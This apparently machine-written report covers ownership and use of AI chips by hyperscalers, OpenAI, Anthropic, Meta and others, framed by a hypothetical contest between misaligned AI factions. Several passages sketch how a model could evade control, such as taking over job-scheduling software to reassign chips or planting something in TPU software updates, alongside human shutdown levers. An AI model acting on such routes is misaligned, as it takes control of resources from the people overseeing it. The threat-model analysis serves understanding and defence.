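# Who holds the world's AI compute, and whether human-held chips could decide a contest between AI factions

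## AI chips, who holds them, and the idea of a contest between AI systems

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) supply most of it, and Google and Amazon add large numbers of chips of their own design. Most public figures on chip ownership come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales through 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Five American companies with very large data centers, the "hyperscalers" Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own roughly 70% of the capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, own almost none and rent nearly everything they use.

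Who holds these chips matters for trade policy, for competition between companies, and in one kind of AI catastrophe scenario. In the familiar version, a single misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, escapes human control and meets no rival. In the other version, two or more misaligned systems emerge at about the same time, and their goals conflict with each other and with human goals. Each has copies running in many data centers, and none can yet defeat the others. People still control part of the world's AI chips.

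An AI faction is one AI system, or several acting together, with all its running copies. If two factions were in a contest, each could use the chips that humans hold, and each would be worse off if its rival got them. That gives people something to trade. They could lend the chips to whichever faction offered better terms, run a third AI that they trust more, or switch the machines off. A block of chips is pivotal when its holders can change the winner by choosing which faction to join. On the crude assumption that the larger side wins, a human-held block equivalent to 2 million H100s is pivotal if one faction has the equivalent of 4 million and the other has 3 million. It isn't pivotal if the first faction has 6 million, because the second would have only 5 million even with the block.

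Compute counts as "human-held" only if people can start, stop and assign it without the consent of any AI faction. A company may legally own a data center while a misaligned AI administers the software inside it. The company's chips are then within that AI faction's reach, meaning the compute the faction already uses and any it could take by contract, software access or force.

This scenario is hypothetical and depends on conditions that may never hold together. One system might get so far ahead that no human-held block of chips could make up the difference. Two systems of similar strength might prefer to divide the chips rather than fight and lose some. People might not notice a contest until they had given up control of the machines. Data on chip holdings can show how large a block people might have to bargain with and how much of it AI developers already use, but they cannot settle how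 rival AIs would behave.

### Why compute stands in for strength

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, which a faction could easily copy. But each running copy uses memory and processing time on AI chips, so the chips limit how many copies can run at once and how fast each one works. An operator can batch the work of many copies, which gets more total output from a chip but slows each copy, or run fewer copies faster by giving each more of the hardware. The same chips train new models, so a faction with spare compute could improve itself during the contest.

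According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half for inference, the running of finished models. In 2024, it gave research the larger part. The split is a choice, so a faction under pressure could presumably move most of its chips to whichever use it needed more.

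AI chips are a reasonable first measure of each side's strength because they are scarce, physical and slow to manufacture. A faction can copy its software in hours, but building another data center takes longer. The measure is incomplete, because a better model gets more from the same hardware, and electricity, money, weapons or human allies might also decide a contest.

### Counting chips, and three kinds of control

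Chips differ widely in speed, so Epoch converts them all to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The rule in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's. Eight-bit arithmetic uses short, low-precision numbers, which developers now widely use for running models and, at the major labs, for training them. As a formula:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

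Epoch converts chips to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's rating. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed. By this measure, a million of Google's seventh-generation tensor processing units (TPUv7) count as about 2.3 million H100e, and a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips count as about 660,000.

These are rated speeds, and actual performance can differ. An entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per unit of rated compute grew nearly 1.8-fold. In a contest between running AIs, a faction with the newest chips would therefore be stronger than its H100e total suggests, and people left with older chips would be weaker.

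This report uses "installed stock" to mean all AI chips sold to date and "operational stock" to mean those already working in data centers. Epoch AI's sales figures measure the installed stock. Epoch generally counts a chip when its maker books the revenue, which happens on delivery to the first customer. That customer is often a company that assembles servers, so the chip still has to reach its final owner and be installed in a working cluster. Epoch leaves out chipmakers' unsold inventory and does not subtract retired chips. Retirements should make little difference so far, because most of the stock is less than two years old.

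An AI chip can have a different owner, operator and user. The owner holds title to the chip, the operator runs the data center and the software, and the user is the company whose AI work runs on the chip. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is an example of this split. According to Epoch AI, Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing equipment there, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI, which uses the campus, has no known ownership stake. An owner who wants to remove an AI from its chips may need the operator's help. The operator can revoke the AI's access directly, unless the AI has taken over the systems that grant access.

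Epoch's ownership data are meant to show which company controls the compute, so they follow legal title only loosely. Epoch credits a jointly owned data center to the technology company behind it and ignores whether the chips are collateral for a loan. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch counts them as the cloud company's.

### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI starts from chipmakers' financial accounts. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of revenue from computing products in its fiscal year 2025, which ended in January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the three quarters after that. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip models using remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports, then uses estimated prices to convert the dollars into numbers of chips.

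Nvidia has said repeatedly that large cloud companies or hyperscalers bring in about half of its data center revenue, but it does not give each company's share. To estimate how the chips are divided among buyers, Epoch AI uses figures from outside analysts. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent, Alphabet. Chip counts for 2024 from the research firm Omdia also put Microsoft far ahead, at 485,000 against Meta's 224,000.

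Epoch then checks these shares against the companies' spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue had stayed constant, the portion of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, which looked implausible for a company investing heavily in AI. Epoch therefore raised Meta's share from about 11% to about 13%. It also makes a smaller correction for bulk discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other buyers, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* near one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, they get 3% to 6% more chips.

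Epoch estimates other holdings with less inference. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group. For CoreWeave, the largest of the newer, smaller cloud companies known as neoclouds, it uses the GPU counts and power capacity that the company reports to investors. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, it uses the capacity of the two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee.

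Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch uses Monte Carlo sampling. A program draws a value for each uncertain input, such as Nvidia's total shipments or Meta's share of them, from a range of plausible values. It then computes every owner's holdings and repeats the process many times. The median result is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% interval. For most of the chip sales estimates, the interval extends about a factor of 1.5 above and below the median. Two owners' intervals can overlap even when it is fairly certain which one holds more, because an error in Nvidia's total shipments would raise or lower both estimates together.

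The split among companies is the least certain part of the estimate. The latest detailed breakdown from analysts dates from January 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so much of the result depends on extrapolating older shares. Nvidia's statements constrain the combined total for the hyperscalers but provide little information about how much Amazon and Google each hold. Epoch considers its evidence on Oracle even weaker.

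### Owners at the end of 2025

The five hyperscalers held 71% of the installed stock in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, almost 4 million of it in TPUs, and Chinese companies' combined holdings at just over 5% of the total. The newsletter *Weekly*, quoting the New York Times, puts the Chinese holdings at 1.16 million H100e. The table's shares are percentages of 20 million H100e. The combined figure for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle and the figure for all other owners come from subtraction.

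| Owner | Installed stock, end of 2025 (H100e) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | 11–12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | about 7 million | about 35% |
| *Five hyperscalers together* | *about 14 million* | *71%* |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1.2 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | about 4% |
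| xAI (SpaceX) | about 0.55 million | about 3% |
| All other owners | about 3.2 million | about 16% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows, but a second calculation gives nearly the same number. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has sold a little over 13 million H100e in total and that roughly a quarter of this compute belongs to owners it does not list, which makes the unlisted part about 3.3 million. Neoclouds other than CoreWeave may own most of it. The rest belongs to businesses that buy their own machines, research laboratories, and national projects that governments promote but companies mostly own.

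Some of the compute in the last row is probably in China. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips there in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian clouds, in violation of US export controls. China's official 5% share excludes these chips. Counting them in China's row instead of the last one would raise its share to between 7% and 14%.

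Neither Epoch's ownership data nor its estimates of use extend past December 2025. Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of its analysis of hyperscaler ownership because the numbers were not final. Total compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the absolute amounts in the table are well out of date. The shares change more slowly, with the hyperscalers gaining eight percentage points in seven quarters.

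### How much of the stock is running

Published world totals differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million H100e, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million, and Epoch's later figure is the 20 million used above. The counts stop at different dates, which probably explains much of the difference, since the stock roughly tripled during 2025.

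That growth also makes the total depend heavily on how long chips take to install. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to service, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate. With a delay of two quarters, the figure falls to about 12 million. A simple calculation gives similar figures. When a stock triples in a year, going back *q* quarters divides it by 3 to the power *q*/4, which turns 20 million into about 15 million for one quarter and 11.5 million for two.

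Epoch's reference case assumes one quarter between Nvidia booking a sale and the chips entering service, but the true delay could be shorter or longer. CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was bringing some chips into service within weeks of getting access to the buildings. However, CoreWeave's figure may not include the time it takes to ship servers from the assembler to the cloud company. If a contest began tomorrow, only chips already in operation would count at first. Chips still in warehouses would matter in a longer contest, and the people who control the warehouses and electrical connections would then have something valuable too.

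### Users at the end of 2025

Chip use is harder to estimate than ownership because developers seldom say which chips they have. OpenAI is the best-documented case. It disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center power for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that figure into a chip count. Epoch first estimates the power for the computing equipment alone at 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291. This estimate allows for rounding, error in the disclosure, and a 10% chance that the disclosed figure includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch then assumes that OpenAI's suppliers installed Nvidia chips in the same mix that Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, and it converts watts into chips and chips into H100e.

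That yields 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation yields 1.64 million, using OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the going rental price of a GPU. The two methods start from different facts about the company, so their agreement is reassuring.

Epoch AI gives medians and intervals for the five American developers it believes have the most compute. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

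| User | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100e, median) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | estimated part of Google's fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | power estimate in an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | estimated part of Meta's fleet |
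| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | capacity of its Memphis data centers |

Many of the same chips appear in both tables, so adding the totals together would count them twice. A TPU that Anthropic rents from Google, for example, is counted under Google in the first table and under Anthropic in the second. The quality of the evidence also varies by row. The Anthropic estimate rests mainly on a competitor's memo to its investors, so Epoch allows for a larger error. For DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, the size of the parent company's fleet is fairly well known, but it is less clear how much of it goes to advertising systems, cloud customers and other work.

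Epoch is also inconsistent about what counts as use. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models themselves and sell access to customers. Epoch includes this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but probably excludes it for OpenAI, which doesn't pay for it. Adding the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about a quarter. The difference is minor for accounting but could be serious in a contest, because copies of one faction's model might already be running on hundreds of thousands of H100e operated by a different company.

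The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of everything sold, 38% of the operational stock if installation takes one quarter, and 51% if it takes two. The last figure is likely too high, because a longer delay would also mean OpenAI was running older, slower chips, which would lower its estimate. Epoch judged in May 2026 that the five together used less than half of the world's operational compute. So at the end of 2025, at least half of the running chips were probably doing other work, from ranking social media posts to serving smaller developers' models. These figures don't show how many of those chips people could keep from an AI faction, since much of that work runs in the same companies' data centers as the leading models.

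### Shares by country

An older, widely cited count gives a different picture of China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found 75% of the computing performance in its data set in the United States and 15% in China. The data set listed individual large systems and their locations, but it covered only a small part of the world's capacity and stopped in early 2025, before most of the chips in the tables above had shipped. A count of known sites depends on what companies and governments choose to reveal, and in a small sample a few large Chinese systems can raise China's share substantially.

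Newer country figures come from trade data. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the underlying method as relying on customs records and on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. It also reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the chips by number, many of them slower models. The report wrongly describes Epoch as part of the University of Washington, but its main percentages match Epoch's.

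China's shares of 10% by location and 5% by official ownership are compatible, because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and the two counts cover different periods. The American share is larger by ownership than by location. The hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI together own about 78% of the installed stock, compared with the 72% that went to the United States, and American hyperscalers commonly build data centers abroad. The government that could send police to those foreign sites or cut their power is not the one that regulates their owner.

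## Google and Meta: owners that also build AI models

Google and Meta each own chips, run data centers and train AI models. If a model built by either company became an AI faction, no outside cloud company could cut it off from most of its hardware. Both companies use much of their compute for other work, such as choosing advertisements and recommending videos, and Google also rents chips to customers. By reassigning those chips, either company could make its own model much stronger without buying more chips.

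### Google's fleet

Epoch AI attributes Google's lead over every other owner to its TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, the other hyperscalers rely mostly on Nvidia. The median estimate for Google at the end of 2025 is 4.98 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million. TPUs supply about 3.7 million and Nvidia GPUs about 1.2 million.

A good part of this fleet was not yet running because many of the chips were very new. The fleet had grown from 1.36 million H100e a year earlier. Allowing for installation time, Epoch AI estimates that about 3.4 million H100e were in operation.

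Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025, and that slightly more than half would in 2026. It isn't clear whether the split is measured in processing capacity, electricity or money. The cloud share includes chips rented to outside companies, such as Anthropic, but also chips that run DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The internal share covers DeepMind's research and training, the consumer versions of Gemini, and Google's other uses of AI, including advertising, search, maps and translation.

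Epoch AI combines these in one formula:

DeepMind's compute = running fleet × (*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*)

Here *c* is the cloud business's share of the fleet (median 50%), *a* is DeepMind's share of the cloud portion (median 35%), and *b* is DeepMind's share of the internal portion (median 57%). These medians give DeepMind 46% of the running fleet, or 1.58 million H100e. Multiplying them out also gives a rough breakdown of the whole fleet.

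| Use of Google's running chips, end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Gemini for business customers, through Google Cloud | about 0.6 million |
| Other cloud customers | about 1.1 million |
| DeepMind's research and training, and consumer Gemini | about 1.0 million |
| Advertising, search and other internal work | about 0.7 million |

The cloud share comes from Google, but *a* and *b* are largely guesses. Epoch AI estimates *a* by comparing Google with Anthropic, which probably sold more AI to businesses and ran its models on less than a million H100e. Gemini's business customers should therefore have needed less than that.

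The main clue to *b* is an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly AI research and came to $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year and used about 900,000 H100e for it. DeepMind pays less per unit of compute because it uses Google's own chips, without a cloud company's profit margin. On that basis, DeepMind's research could have occupied around a million H100e, but nobody outside Alphabet knows how the money was split between chips, salaries and data.

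The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone used roughly 40% of Google's compute. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement. If half the compute went to the cloud business, training would have used four fifths of the rest, leaving little for consumer Gemini, search and an advertising business about as large as Meta's.

### Why DeepMind may not have had more compute than OpenAI

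Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but DeepMind needed about 51% of Google's running fleet to match OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e. Google's cloud business took half the fleet, so DeepMind could pass 50% only if it used more compute from the cloud half than Google's other products used from the internal half. Epoch AI guessed in May 2026 that it used less.

The evidence can't settle whether DeepMind or OpenAI was ahead, because DeepMind's 90% interval contains all of OpenAI's. The evidence that DeepMind had only part of Google's fleet is much stronger. Equating an AI faction's strength with its parent company's chip holdings would therefore overstate a Google model's starting position by a factor of two or three.

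Google's managers have since said that they allocate compute to frontier AI first and then to Search, YouTube and the main cloud products, according to the summary of Alphabet's second-quarter call in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Yet The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, citing a Bloomberg story, reports that Google's own researchers have had to queue for TPUs because the company has sold so much capacity to outsiders. Both accounts could be true if the flagship training runs come first and smaller research projects compete with paying customers for what remains.

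### TPUs that Google no longer owns

TPU production has grown quickly since those estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100e and twice the compute of the previous quarter. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips. That quarter's shipments equaled more than half of Google's entire TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales derives TPU volumes from a cost model and Broadcom's likely profit margin.

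Some of those chips went to companies other than Google. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google had previously rented out TPUs only through its own cloud, but by February 2026 wanted to sell them to customers for their own data centers. Some months earlier, SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* had described plans to sell whole systems to several companies and put Anthropic's demand at a million TPUs or more.

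By October 2026, the sales were under way. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said the company was putting TPU systems in customers' data centers and widening supply through Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Google also sells TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said shipments of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, for Anthropic were increasing (Constellation Research, *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*).

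This makes older ownership data a poor guide to who owns new TPUs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google, and Epoch planned to revisit that rule once Broadcom began selling to outsiders. The figure of 2 million H100e does not separate Google's chips from anyone else's. According to Statementdog, Google's managers expected TPU sales to bring in a little revenue in 2026 and much more in 2027. But if Broadcom sells some TPUs directly to their users, Google's accounts may understate how many TPUs others own.

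Google has about a hundred TPU customers. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, named several, including Apple, the trading firms Citadel Securities and Jump Trading, and the California Institute of Technology, as 黃 reported in *雲端營收翻倍 Google仍燒91億現金* (2026). Most probably still rent the chips. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* describes the market outside Google Cloud as relatively concentrated. Google's talks with the neoclouds CoreWeave and Crusoe about hosting TPUs produced little, so it turned to a newer company, Fluidstack, to supply Anthropic, and guaranteed billions of dollars of the associated leases and debt.

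In a contest, who buys the chips would matter more than how many are sold. A TPU that Google sells to Anthropic goes to another AI developer and could end up serving a rival faction, while one in a trading firm's building may stay with people who have no frontier model of their own.

After such a sale, Google no longer holds the machine but may still have some influence over it. Haranas quotes Kurian describing a TPU system as a package of hardware, system software and compilers, the programs that translate a model's code into instructions for the chip. If a Google model had taken over the company's software development, it might be able to hide something in an update. Buyers could refuse updates if they suspected a problem in time.

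### Meta's fleet

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, with 1.84 million from Nvidia chips and about 0.46 million from AMD chips. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Meta designs itself because the company had few of them in 2025. The omission will matter more in later counts because Broadcom's shipments of custom chips for Meta were rising in 2026, according to Constellation Research.

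Meta's largest use of AI outside its research laboratory is choosing which posts, videos and advertisements each user sees. These recommendation systems are large transformers, the same kind of neural network as language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. Epoch AI notes that Meta credits its recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Because advertising brings in over $200 billion a year, Meta has a strong reason to allocate chips to these systems.

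Meta does not publish how it divides its AI chips between frontier AI and recommendation systems. It told investors in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but frontier AI could still have received more than half the chips, because the core business also includes non-AI spending. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of capital spending goes to AI and 51% goes to the core business. If all the non-AI spending, 30% of the total, belongs to the core business, recommendation systems get the remaining 21%. That is 30% of the AI spending, so frontier AI could have received the other 70%.

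Outside estimates from mid-2025 are closer to an even split. Some industry commentators said on a podcast that recommendation systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to its frontier lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI uses a median of 52% for the lab's share, with an interval of 33% to 81%. Meta was running about 1.7 million H100e, so the median implies roughly 0.9 million for the lab and about 0.8 million for the rest of the company.

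Meta then moved further toward frontier AI. It spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and it hired researchers from competitors. Mark Zuckerberg promised its AI laboratory more compute per researcher than any rival had. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, while Meta's total compute nearly tripled. The laboratory's growth is uncertain because the 2024 starting figure rests on a guess about how Meta divided its chips. Zuckerberg's promise is also weak evidence of how much compute the laboratory has, since it might exclude the largest training runs and the chips that serve users.

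Meta also began to rent. In 2025, it reportedly signed contracts with four cloud companies:

- CoreWeave, for $14.2 billion through 2031
- Google, for $10 billion over six years
- Oracle, for about $20 billion over an unknown period
- Nebius, a neocloud, for $3 billion over five years

If the Oracle contract also lasts six years, these contracts total between $7 billion and $8 billion a year. At $1.34 per H100e an hour, the median price in Epoch AI's model, that would be enough to rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, more than a quarter of what Meta owned.

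Little of this capacity was available at first. CoreWeave earned about $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each contributed more than 10% of it. Meta was therefore spending at most $800 million a year there, about a third of the contract's eventual rate. Epoch AI estimates that Meta rented only about 90,000 H100e of compute at the end of 2025, and possibly none. Meta signed another contract with CoreWeave in April 2026, and it was in talks with Google about buying millions of TPUs, according to SiliconANGLE. As the rented capacity arrives, Meta will own a smaller share of the compute it uses, and four cloud companies will be able to cut off part of its supply.

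### If the company's own model were a faction

Suppose that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's model had become the two factions at the end of 2025, and that the side with more compute would win. On the median estimates, OpenAI's model would lead by 160,000 H100e. Google had about 700,000 H100e doing internal work unrelated to DeepMind, and moving less than a quarter of that to Gemini would put it ahead without breaking any cloud contracts. If Gemini got all of Google's running chips, it would have 3.4 million H100e, almost twice OpenAI's total. Meta's lab could go from about 1 million to 1.8 million H100e in the same way, slightly more than OpenAI.

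So in that example, the people who assign chips inside Google could decide the outcome without building or buying anything. The reassigned machines would still need suitable software. Epoch AI also cautions that chips with equal H100e ratings can differ in memory and in how well their software works. A chip that Meta chose for ranking advertisements may be less useful for language models than its rating suggests.

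The cloud half would be harder to reassign. By the end of September 2026, customers had reportedly committed to $561 billion of future purchases from Google Cloud, and Google expected to deliver a little more than half within two years. Those customers would notice if they lost their machines, and a few of them develop frontier models. Taking chips from Search or advertising would attract less notice but would cost money. Search and related advertising brought in $63.3 billion in the quarter ending in September, while heavy capital spending left Alphabet with negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion. But Alphabet had $265 billion in cash and securities, so lost revenue would hardly constrain it in a contest that lasted only weeks.

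Outsiders do have some leverage over Google. Google was due to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026, for $920 million a month. Epoch AI converts those GPUs to about 280,000 H100e, and SpaceX could withdraw them. Electricity suppliers and governments could shut down some of the data centers that Google owns. But no outside cloud company could revoke a Google model's access to Google's main fleet, the way Microsoft or Oracle could revoke an OpenAI model's access to their chips.

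People at the two companies still decide what runs where, so by this report's definition, most of the chips doing other work are human-held. How long that lasts depends on how much of the administration they delegate to AI models. On Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said a team working on Chrome expected to finish a two-year project in three months by having AI models rewrite the code. Rewriting a browser gives a model no control over data centers. But if Google used Gemini to rewrite the software that schedules jobs and grants access to machines, Gemini might be able to reassign the chips itself, with no second company operating the hardware and checking what it did.

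A shutdown is also simpler when a single company is in charge. Google's staff could stop Gemini on Google's own machines without negotiating with an outside owner or waiting for a court. But they would have to notice the problem while they still controlled the scheduling software, and be willing to interrupt products that billions of people use.

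## OpenAI and Anthropic: AI developers that run on rented chips

Unlike Google, OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips from cloud companies. If one of their models became an AI faction, people at those companies could cut off its access to the chips. How much that would weaken the faction depends on how many cloud companies its developer rents from and how much compute each one supplies.

### OpenAI's fleet

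OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It mostly rents chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for years. Epoch AI can therefore estimate each year's additions from Nvidia's recent sales.

Epoch AI divides the added megawatts among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to the power each model's sales would need. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each. Epoch AI would then assign 60 of every 100 added megawatts to the H100s.

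These wattages include each chip's share of the server, networking and other computing equipment. Epoch AI's actual figure for an H100 is about 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had an estimated 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for each Blackwell chip, which gives:

H100e per megawatt = (1.48 × 1 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 0.001453 + 0.002090) ≈ 945

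At that rate, the 1,950 megawatts in Epoch AI's central estimate would run about 1.84 million H100e. The full model, which also includes OpenAI's less efficient A100s, has a median of 1.74 million. Epoch AI estimates about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. Compute thus grew about 17-fold in two years while power grew less than tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

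In 2026, OpenAI rented chips mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. It had also signed with Google in 2025, and it added Amazon in February 2026. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that in November OpenAI arranged to use 457 megawatts of AMD chips from a smaller cloud company over six years.

### Anthropic's fleet

The OpenAI memo behind Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic put the company at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so Nvidia's sales can't show what was in its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that about 52% of the power went to Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to GPUs and TPUs, which average 977:

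1,380 megawatts × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The assumed Trainium share makes little difference. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Anthropic's reported spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. The company spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, but the memo puts its power at almost three quarters of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if its Trainium chips and TPUs were cheap to rent.

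Amazon's data centers are better evidence because outsiders can observe them. Epoch AI estimates that the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, had 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. An Amazon site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also uses, had about 200,000. Together, the two sites would account for 56% of Anthropic's estimated compute, and New Carlisle alone for about 40%. Amazon also rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic elsewhere, so it could have cut off roughly half of Anthropic's compute by itself.

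Google was the other main company renting chips to Anthropic in 2025. During 2026 Anthropic added SpaceX and CoreWeave as suppliers, and a contract with Microsoft took effect in November. It also agreed to take much more capacity from its existing suppliers. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom.

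### Models that cloud companies run themselves

Cloud companies use some of their compute to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that counting this compute would add about 25% to each developer's total. It now considers 25% a high estimate for OpenAI, equal to about 435,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and puts the figure for Anthropic at about 10%.

Epoch AI bases its Anthropic estimate on the company's payments to cloud companies, which totaled $360 million in 2025. Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on sales made through them, which would be 20% to 40% of the revenue. Epoch AI therefore infers sales of roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models. These sales account for only about 10% of Anthropic's total compute because most of its compute spending went to research and training. The estimate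 is rough, since if the cloud companies kept just 20% of the revenue, the sales would have been $1.8 billion and the compute share would be larger.

A developer may have no operational control over these machines, so it may not be able to reassign them to research. OpenAI also has less financial interest in the ones Microsoft runs, because it used to get 20% of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models and has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026. In a contest, Microsoft's staff could shut down the copies of OpenAI's models that Microsoft runs without touching any machine that OpenAI rents. They would have to remember to do this separately, because ending OpenAI's rentals would leave those copies running.

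### The largest sites

Four sites show how much of this compute one provider can have in one place. The power and compute figures are Epoch AI's latest, from November 2026, and the names of the users come from an Epoch AI data set on individual data centers.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Power for computing | Compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
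| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

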